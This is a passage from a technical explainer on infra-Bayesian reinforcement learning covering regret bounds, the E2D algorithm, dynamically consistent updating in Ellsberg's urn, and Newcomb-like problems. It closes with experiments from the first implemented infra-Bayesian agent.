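$$D_H^2(\mu,\nu)=\tfrac12\sum_o\big(\sqrt{\mu(o)}-\sqrt{\nu(o)}\big)^2.$$

For sets, they define an asymmetric distance:

$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D(\mu,\nu).$$

The distance from $\Psi$ to $\Phi$ is zero whenever $\Psi$ lies inside $\Phi$. For example, the narrow tiger law puts the chance of survival without management between 0.90 and 0.92, and the wide law puts it between 0.80 and 0.92. The distance from narrow to wide is zero because the wide law allows everything the narrow one does. The distance from wide to narrow is about 0.10 because the wide law allows a survival chance of 0.80, which is 0.10 below the narrow law's minimum.

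Now let $\hat P(a)$ be the agent's predicted distribution for action $a$, and $\hat V(a)$ the expected reward under it. The agent chooses a distribution $p$ over actions. An imaginary critic then assigns each law a weight $w(\Lambda)$, with the weights adding up to at most one. The "fuzzy" decision-estimation coefficient for this prediction is

$$\min_p\max_w\Big\{\sum_\Lambda w(\Lambda)\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[V^*_\Lambda-\hat V(a)\big]\ :\ \sum_\Lambda w(\Lambda)\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\hat P(a)\to\Lambda(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

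The critic can give full weight to a law close to the prediction, but at most half weight to a law at twice the permitted squared distance. Appel and Kosoy needed this gradual cutoff because the sharp cutoff in the original theory did not let them control regret under the more distant laws.

Suppose the conservation group predicts a survival rate of 0.94 with management and 0.82 without. Managing is worth 0.84 and doing nothing is worth 0.82. The prediction fits the wide law exactly, but for doing nothing its squared distance from the narrow law is about 0.0068. If the group does nothing with probability $p$, it loses $0.02p$ compared with always managing. The narrow law, whose maximin value is 0.90, adds 0.06 times its weight, which is at most $\varepsilon^2/(0.0068p)$. The sum of these two terms is smallest, at about $0.84\varepsilon$, when $p$ is about $21\varepsilon$.

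With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the group should do nothing 21% of the time, which gives a coefficient of 0.0084. The coefficient would be 0.06 if the group always managed, because managing never tests the narrow law, and about 0.021 if it always did nothing, even though that would test the law constantly.

### From estimates to decisions

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm, E2D (Estimations to Decisions), repeats four steps:

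1. Get a prediction $\hat P$ from an estimator that has seen the history.
2. Find the distribution over actions that achieves the minimum in the coefficient, using only the laws not yet ruled out.
3. Draw an action from it and observe the outcome.
4. Rule out every law whose total expected squared distance from the predictions so far exceeds a limit $\beta$.

The estimator can't just use Bayes' rule, because a law doesn't give each outcome a single probability. Appel and Kosoy use a simulated betting market instead, an idea they took partly from earlier work on forecasting. Each law has a bettor with some wealth, and the market's odds are the prediction. The bettor backs the distribution $\mu$ in its credal set that is closest to the odds. When outcome $o$ occurs, the bettor's wealth changes by a factor of

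$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(o)}{\hat P(o)}}+D_H^2(\hat P,\mu).$$

If the odds were correct, this factor would average 1. If the law is true and the odds are far from its credal set, the bettor profits on average. But the estimator sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, and no bettor's wealth can exceed that total. The predictions therefore can't stay far from a true law for long. With $n$ laws, the total expected squared distance between the predictions and any true law is at most $\beta=\ln(2n/\delta)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This bound doesn't grow with time and is close to what Bayesian updating achieves with ordinary hypotheses.

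A prediction can be close to a true law and still overstate the reward. Suppose a true law guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from some arm, the arm's actual average is 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is inside the credal set, so its distance from the law is zero, but it is too high in every round, and an agent could keep choosing the arm because of it. To prevent this, the market includes a pessimistic bettor that starts with almost half of the wealth and profits when rewards fall short of the predictions. This keeps the total overstatement below a limit $\alpha$ that grows like $\sqrt T$.

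The main theorem combines these pieces. With $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$, the regret of E2D under every law in the class is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is the coefficient for the worst possible prediction. The last term covers the small chance that one of the estimator's limits fails. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, as it did for the tigers, the first term grows like $\sqrt{\beta T}$. Setting $\delta=1/\sqrt T$ then keeps the total at $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms.

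To handle an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy pick finitely many laws that approximate the rest and slightly enlarge their credal sets, so that whenever some law in the original class is true, at least one of the enlarged laws is also true. For the linear bandits of Kosoy's thesis, the new method reduces the factor $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$, which matches the classical theory.

### Which classes are learnable

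Appel and Kosoy also proved a lower bound for every algorithm, but it doesn't match the upper bound. If the coefficient shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, E2D's regret grows like $T^{3/4}$ (ignoring estimation errors), while the lower bound only rules out growth slower than about $T^{1/2}$. For $\varepsilon^{1/3}$, the two rates are $T^{5/6}$ and $T^{3/4}$.

The two bounds are still enough to settle the coarser question of whether a class is power-law learnable, meaning that some algorithm has regret of at most order $T^q$ for some $q<1$. A class is power-law learnable if its coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and a good enough estimator exists. It is not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$. With finitely many laws and outcomes, the betting market is always a good enough estimator, so power-law learnability depends only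 on the coefficient. The result doesn't cover classes whose average regret goes to zero more slowly than any negative power of $T$, for example at the rate $1/\log T$.

### Learning a robust MDP

For robust MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, Tian and colleagues proved the best earlier regret bound. Their algorithm, V-ol, keeps an optimistic estimate of the value of each state at each step and treats the choice of action there as a small adversarial bandit problem. It doesn't model the opponent, so it is fast and needs little memory. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, V-ol's regret after $T$ episodes is about $H(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for large $T$.

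Appel and Kosoy reach a regret bound of about $H(S^3AT)^{1/2}$. The class of all robust MDPs is too large for their estimator, so they replace each robust MDP with a simpler law. For each state and step, the simpler law recommends one action and sets a minimum for the expected reward plus the value of the next state. It places no constraint on what happens after any other action. If the original robust MDP is true, so is the simpler law, and low regret under the simpler law implies low regret under the original.

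Ignoring constants and logarithms, this second bound is smaller than the first only when

$$T>S^7A.$$

With 10 states and 5 actions, that takes 50 million episodes. At that point both bounds allow an average regret of $H/S^2$ per episode, which is 0.1 if an episode has 10 steps. Since these are only upper bounds, they don't show which algorithm would do better in practice. The better exponent matters in theory, but a user with a problem of this size would have little reason to run enough episodes to benefit from it.

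In *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) obtained a square-root bound for Tian's original games. They also explained why methods like V-ol have trouble doing better than $T^{2/3}$. Suppose a state gives the learner no loss for the first 990,000 of a million rounds, then a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. The running average of the loss never rises above 0.01, so the learner's estimates for those last rounds add up to at most 100, while its actual loss is 10,000. Giving recent rounds more weight reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. They proved that this trade-off makes regret of order $T^{2/3}$ unavoidable for a close relative of V-ol. Their own algorithm avoids the trade-off by keeping a huge collection of candidate tables, each predicting the future losses from every state.

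| Bound | Approximate regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | $H(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Efficient |
| Appel and Kosoy | $H(S^3AT)^{1/2}$ | No efficient method given |
| Liu and colleagues | $H^{3/2}S(AT)^{1/2}$ | Exponential in the number of states |

(All three rows use the same reward scale and count $S$ states at each step.)

The rows don't all use the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues point out that Appel and Kosoy's adversary can respond to the learner's actual action, whereas the players in Tian's games move simultaneously. In a guessing game where the learner wins by matching the opponent's coin, a learner that randomizes wins half the time if both move simultaneously, but never wins if the opponent moves second. Appel and Kosoy's guarantee would then be relative to a value of zero instead of one half, so it doesn't apply to Tian's games. The lower value is the right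 benchmark in a robust MDP, because Murphy chooses after seeing the action.

### Can anyone run these algorithms?

In 2023, Matolcsi complained that researchers had proved hardly any properties of infra-Bayesian agents that couldn't also be proved for AIXI. He didn't find this surprising, since only two people had worked on the theory for a few years. He added that researchers had done little work on computation because more basic questions were still open, and that learning would be very slow with a class of laws general enough for the real world.

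The bounds from 2024 and 2025 largely resolve the complaint about missing results. They apply to agents whose hypotheses leave much of the environment unspecified, and they show how regret depends on the size of the problem. The complaint about computation is now the stronger of the two. Each round of E2D requires optimizing over distributions of actions, and in a robust MDP each of those actions is a whole policy. Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve square-root regret in robust MDPs. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues also listed the corresponding question for their games as open.

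For bandits, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* analyzes a learner whose regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ if it can exactly carry out its rule for choosing an arm. The learner averages outcomes over blocks of rounds. Longer blocks give more accurate averages but waste more rounds when the current choice is bad, and balancing these two effects gives the $T^{2/3}$ rate.

In 2023, Kosoy replied to such criticism that infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is "just a desideratum, not a concrete algorithm". It sets a standard that many algorithms might meet. She cited Tian's result and her own forthcoming work on bandits as evidence that good algorithms exist for natural classes. She also noted that the standard is easy to meet if the rate doesn't matter, because an agent can treat every policy as a separate arm and try them all, but she dismissed this as blind trial and error. With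 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are $5^{100}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{70}$.

V-ol shows that an efficient algorithm can have low robust regret when there are few states and the agent can see which one it is in. Most real agents see only part of the state. Kosoy thought it very likely that an algorithm with a good regret bound exists for this case too, but nobody had proposed one when she wrote. Even in an ordinary MDP with hidden states and known probabilities, finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers generally believe that no fast method exists for such problems. Ordinary MDPs are a special case of robust ones, so adding credal sets can't make the general problem easier.

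Kosoy regards this difficulty as separate from the conceptual problems that infra-Bayesianism addresses, and it does affect every theory of reinforcement learning. But it is more awkward for infra-Bayesianism, because the argument for using laws depends on the agent's limited computing power, which also restricts the learning algorithms the agent can run.

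## Updating, Newcomb-like problems and the first implementation

The algorithms behind the regret bounds commit to a whole policy at the start of each episode. An agent that decides step by step has to revise its beliefs as it goes, and the obvious way to revise a credal set can make the agent abandon a good plan.

### Three colors of ball

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg devised an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. *On rereading Savage* (2021) goes through his bets. A maximin agent values a \$1 prize for drawing red at 1/3 of a dollar and the same prize for drawing black at nothing, since there may be no black balls. If yellow also wins in both bets, the agent prefers "black or yellow", which wins with probability exactly 2/3, to "red or yellow", which wins with probability only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls. The agent's preference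 has reversed, although a principle of the statistician Leonard Savage implies that letting yellow win in both bets should make no difference. Ellsberg thought that many people's preferences reverse in the same way.

Suppose the agent wins automatically if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent hears "not yellow" and must bet on red or black. Before the draw, the best plan is to bet on black, which wins with probability 2/3 overall.

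The agent then hears "not yellow" and applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in its credal set separately. If the urn has $B$ black balls, the probability of black is now $B/(30+B)$, which is between 0 and 2/3, so the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1. Red has the better worst case, 1/3 against 0, so the agent bets on red. An agent that always does this follows the plan it had rejected, which may win only a third of the time.

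The agent's mistake is to guard against an urn with no black balls while ignoring that it would win automatically two times out of three from that urn, which has 60 yellow balls. Separate updating also ignores how probable the observation was for each urn. The agent takes both urns equally seriously after observing "not yellow", even though that observation is certain if the 60 balls are all black and has probability 1/3 if they are all yellow.

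*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) analyzes the problem as a game against a bookie who picks the distribution. Updating every distribution separately is the best worst-case response if the bookie picks after the observation, but not if the bookie picks before it. The game in which the bookie picks before the observation is the right one here, because announcing a color doesn't change the urn's contents.

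*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) discusses a different repair, which enlarges the credal set until updating each distribution separately causes no preference reversals. The enlarged set pairs every probability of yellow allowed by the original set with every allowed split between red and black. For this urn, it includes a distribution under which all 90 balls are red, so the agent gives up its knowledge that 60 of them are not. The agent is now consistent, but only because it prefers red from the start.

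### Storing the value of the yellow branch

Appel and Kosoy keep the original set and store more information about each distribution. An a-measure is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda\ge0$ is a scale, and $b\ge0$ is a constant that stores value from branches already ruled out. It values a payoff $f$ at

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b.$$

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and the value of a payoff is the lowest value it has under any of them. The full definition adds some technical conditions, including that a payoff of 0 has value 0 and a payoff of 1 has value 1. A credal set is the special case in which every $\lambda$ is 1 and every $b$ is 0.

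Suppose the agent observes an event $L$, and let $g$ be the payoff it would have received if $L$ had not happened. The update changes each a-measure as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu\,\mathbf 1_L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[(1-\mathbf 1_L)\,g]\big).$$

The first part deletes the outcomes that didn't happen and leaves the remaining probabilities unchanged, so a distribution that predicted the observation badly has a smaller total. The second part adds the expected payoff from the deleted outcomes to the constant. The agent then shifts and rescales the set so that payoffs of 0 and 1 again have values 0 and 1, which doesn't affect how it ranks its options.

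In the urn, $L$ is "not yellow" and $g$ is 1, because yellow wins. It is enough to check the two extreme urns:

| The 60 other balls | Red | Black | Stored value | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The worst-case values are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, as before the draw, and the agent keeps to its plan. Economists call this dynamic consistency, meaning that an agent makes the same choice after an observation as it would have planned beforehand. The set needs no rescaling in this example.

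With a single distribution, the stored value adds the same amount to every option and the rescaling removes it, which leaves Bayes' rule. With a prior over laws, the update also multiplies each law's weight by the difference between two worst-case values of that law: one if everything after the observation goes perfectly, and one if it goes as badly as possible. For an ordinary distribution, that difference is the probability of the observation.

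The rule has precedents in economics. Kosoy credits an equivalent rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), and Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) derived dynamically consistent rules for maximin preferences.

Under this rule, the agent's choice depends on what would have happened in a branch it knows has been ruled out, which violates a principle called consequentialism. If yellow had paid nothing, the stored value would be zero and the agent would bet on red after the same announcement. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues explain in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* that people who dislike unknown odds must generally give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. They ran a version of the three-color experiment in which subjects chose both before and after a signal. Most of the subjects who disliked unknown odds satisfied consequentialism, so the infra-Bayesian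 rule does not describe people's behavior well.

An infra-Bayesian agent must also know what it would have earned in branches it never reached, which may take a lot of computation. One reader of the original sequence doubted that agents with limited resources need full consistency. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets, though she expected practical algorithms to use simpler update rules.

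### How to represent a predictor

Planning over whole policies matters most when something in the environment predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Omega, the predictor from the betting game, has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, recommends two-boxing because the contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory, which treats the action as evidence about the contents, recommends one-boxing.

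Omega responds to the agent's policy rather than to its actions, as an ordinary environment would. Appel and Kosoy turn the problem into a set of ordinary environments, one for each prediction Omega might have made, and let Murphy choose among them. With this change alone, the maximin agent would take both boxes, because Murphy could choose a wrong prediction and leave a one-boxer with an empty box, while a two-boxer would still get \$1,000.

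Infra-Bayesianism's first solution was the "Nirvana trick". If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it goes to Nirvana, an imaginary state of very high reward. Murphy chooses whatever is worst for the agent, so he avoids wrong predictions. One-boxing is then worth \$1 million and two-boxing \$1,000. An infinite reward in Nirvana covers more decision problems than one equal to the highest ordinary reward, but it complicates the mathematics and fits less well with learning theory.

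Later versions have no Nirvana. When the agent contradicts the prediction, the probability of that branch becomes zero, so the total probability can be less than one. In Gelb's account of this version, losses range from 0 to 1 and a branch with zero probability adds no loss, so Murphy, who wants losses to be high, again gains nothing from it.

Counterfactual mugging is a harder test, in which a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$100. On tails, it gives the agent \$10,000 if and only if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay once the coin has landed heads, although a policy of paying earns \$4,950 on average and refusing earns nothing.

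Gelb rescales the outcomes so that winning \$10,000 is a loss of 0, losing \$100 is a loss of 1, and getting nothing is a loss of about 0.99. If the agent's policy is to pay and Murphy predicts this, the agent's expected loss is 0.5. If Murphy predicts a refusal instead, the heads branch vanishes when the agent pays, and the tails branch contributes half of 0.99, or 0.495. Murphy therefore does slightly better by predicting correctly. Refusing has a worst-case loss of 0.99, so the agent pays.

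The theory also handles a problem on which evidential decision theory fails and causal decision theory succeeds. A house has a 1% chance of termites that would do \$1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict what the owner will do, sends a letter demanding \$1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. An agent using evidential decision theory pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses and loses \$10,000 on average, whereas an agent that pays gets the letter in 99% of cases and loses \$10,990 on average.

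### Predictions that nobody can prove wrong

These solutions depend on the agent having some chance to contradict a wrong prediction. In one transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the contents of both boxes before choosing. Omega puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing it full. A policy of one-boxing on a full box actually earns \$1 million. But Murphy can choose the prediction that the agent will two-box on seeing a full box, which leaves the box empty. The agent then has no chance to contradict the prediction, so no probability vanishes. Under this law, the agent expects an empty box whatever its policy, so what it would do with a full box makes no difference to its expected payoff. The best it can expect is \$1,000, from taking both boxes.

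Pseudocausality is roughly the condition that what an agent would do in situations its policy gives zero probability has no effect on outcomes. For the exact definition, let $\nu^\pi$ be the distribution over histories when the agent follows $\pi$ and the predictor is right, and let $C_\pi$ be the set of histories in which every action agrees with $\pi$. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

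$$\mathrm{supp}(\nu^\pi)\subseteq C_{\pi^*}\;\Longrightarrow\;\pi\text{ is also optimal},$$

where $\mathrm{supp}$ means the histories with positive probability. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of refusing produces a refusal half the time, which disagrees with the optimal policy, so the condition holds. In the transparent problem, an agent that would always two-box only ever sees an empty box and takes both. The optimal policy "one-box if full, two-box if empty" agrees with that entire history, yet always two-boxing is far from optimal. The other optimal policy, which always one-boxes, fails the test in the same way against a policy of one-boxing only when the box is empty.

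Gelb's series includes a theorem about an agent that repeatedly faces the same pseudocausal problem. As the agent gives more and more weight to the future, the lowest worst-case loss under the law approaches the lowest loss in the real problem. Any family of policies that becomes optimal under the law also becomes optimal in the real problem. So a learning agent that has this law in its hypothesis class and achieves low regret on it must learn to pay the mugger.

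The proof shows why repetition helps. Suppose the agent plays $\pi^*$ in every episode. By pseudocausality, any wrong prediction that makes an episode worse than the optimum has some minimum chance of producing a contradiction. So at most a fraction $\alpha<1$ of the probability survives each such episode, and at most $\alpha^m$ survives $m$ of them. Probability that vanishes carries no loss, so Murphy can make only a few bad predictions before too little probability remains for more to matter. Their effect on the long-run average therefore disappears.

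Adding a little noise makes the theorem apply to the transparent problem. Suppose that when Omega predicts two-boxing, it still fills the box by mistake with probability $\epsilon$. An agent that one-boxes on a full box then has a chance in each episode to prove the prediction wrong. If Murphy keeps predicting two-boxing for $n$ episodes, only $(1-\epsilon)^n$ of the probability remains. With enough episodes, one-boxing on a full box becomes the best policy under the law too.

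Kosoy is inclined to think that agents shouldn't be expected to solve the noiseless version. To do so, they would have to stick to a policy after seeing something that was impossible under their hypothesis, whereas a learning agent should then discard that hypothesis and rely on its others. She would make pseudocausality one of the requirements for a fair decision problem, and accept some inconsistency between plans and actions in problems that don't meet it.

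### Getting out what one put in

In an online discussion with Kosoy, a critic argued that the Nirvana trick had no substance, because it adds impossible cases with an infinite reward just so that the agent will ignore them, when the modeler could cross them out by hand. He thought the theory returned the answer that the modeler had put in, and that its failure on the transparent problem showed this.

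Kosoy answered that the later version doesn't need the trick. This does little to answer the objection, because letting the probability of wrong predictions vanish is a way of crossing them out. Appel has a somewhat better answer, that the trick used to be a "weird hack that happens to work" but now follows from the mathematics. It appears when one takes a description of the whole world, including the agent, and updates it on the agent's policy in the most natural way.

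Kosoy's main reply was that causal and evidential decision theory both assume an agent that already knows how the world works. She argued that the proper comparison is with classical reinforcement learning agents that play such games repeatedly. These agents learn to one-box in the original Newcomb problem, but in general they fail to reach the best reward, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent reaches it in every pseudocausal problem. Work from 2021 by James Bell and colleagues, which Aryal and colleagues cite, supports the claim about classical agents. It shows that agents that learn the values of actions can converge only to "ratifiable" policies. A ratifiable policy is the best choice when the environment already predicts it, but it may be a poor policy overall. The critic said that he expected more of learning agents, including success on the transparent problem. Kosoy suspected that this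 was provably impossible.

The critic seems right about a single game with known rules, where the modeler writes the predictor into the law and choosing the policy is just arithmetic. The convergence theorem goes further because it covers an agent that may start with many laws and no knowledge of which is true. But it doesn't show how a law with a predictor would come to be in the agent's class.

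### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built an agent for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Its beliefs are an infradistribution, a set that can contain infinitely many a-measures. The agent stores only the corners of this set, because the worst case is always at a corner and updating never creates new corners. It can combine beliefs with weights, as a Bayesian does, or without weights, as Knightian uncertainty requires. At each step, it computes the worst-case value of every policy on a grid, draws an action from the policy with the highest such value, and updates its beliefs.

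The first test compared the program's infra-Bayesian agent with an ordinary Bayesian agent. Both had the same prior over a grid of reward probabilities, and the infra-Bayesian agent had only one a-measure, so there was no worst case to consider. In four two-armed bandits with matched random seeds, the two agents made identical choices and had identical regret.

In the second test, each arm's reward probability could change arbitrarily at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, arm 1's probability is 0.7 while arm 2's is 0.4, for a regret of 0.3 per step. A Bayesian agent that is certain arm 1 is better can have a regret of 0.5 per step. But Aryal and colleagues gave their Bayesian agents priors concentrated entirely on one corner of the permitted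 range, and they point out that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent would never switch, even if arm 1 gave more reward for a thousand steps, because under its only law past rewards carry no information about future ones.

The Newcomb test used \$1 in the transparent box and \$10 in the opaque one. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, a predictor with accuracy $a$ predicts one-boxing with probability $p(2a-1)+(1-a)$. The expected reward is therefore

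$$10\,\big[p(2a-1)+(1-a)\big]+(1-p),$$

which increases with $p$ when $10(2a-1)>1$, that is, when $a>0.55$. The agent one-boxed above this accuracy and two-boxed below it, as it should. However, it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and had nothing to learn. Any program that maximized this formula over $p$ would have done the same. The test shows that the code works, but it provides no evidence for Kosoy's reply, which was about learning.

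The last test is the most informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The published regret figures imply a chance of about 1% per pull and 100 pulls per run. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is which, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky.

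| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, without needing information about how common risky worlds were. A Bayesian agent whose prior gave safe worlds a 99% probability did terribly. Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from the agent's beliefs, barely helped, and catastrophes still occurred in 64.5% of runs.

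Where most worlds were safe, caution led to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it about 99 times out of 100. The medians don't reflect the Bayesian agent's few catastrophes. These happened in 1.5% of runs and lost 1,000 points each, an average of about 15 points a run, so the Bayesian agent probably still did better on average. The results favor the infra-Bayesian agent when a designer has no good idea how common the danger is, and the Bayesian agent when the designer does.

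The program handles only small hypothesis classes, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that its regret grows linearly with time, not at the $\sqrt T$ rates that Appel and Kosoy proved possible. It also can't yet make multi-step decisions. Appel and Kosoy designed the update rule to keep an agent to its plan in such decisions, but these experiments didn't require the agent to do that.
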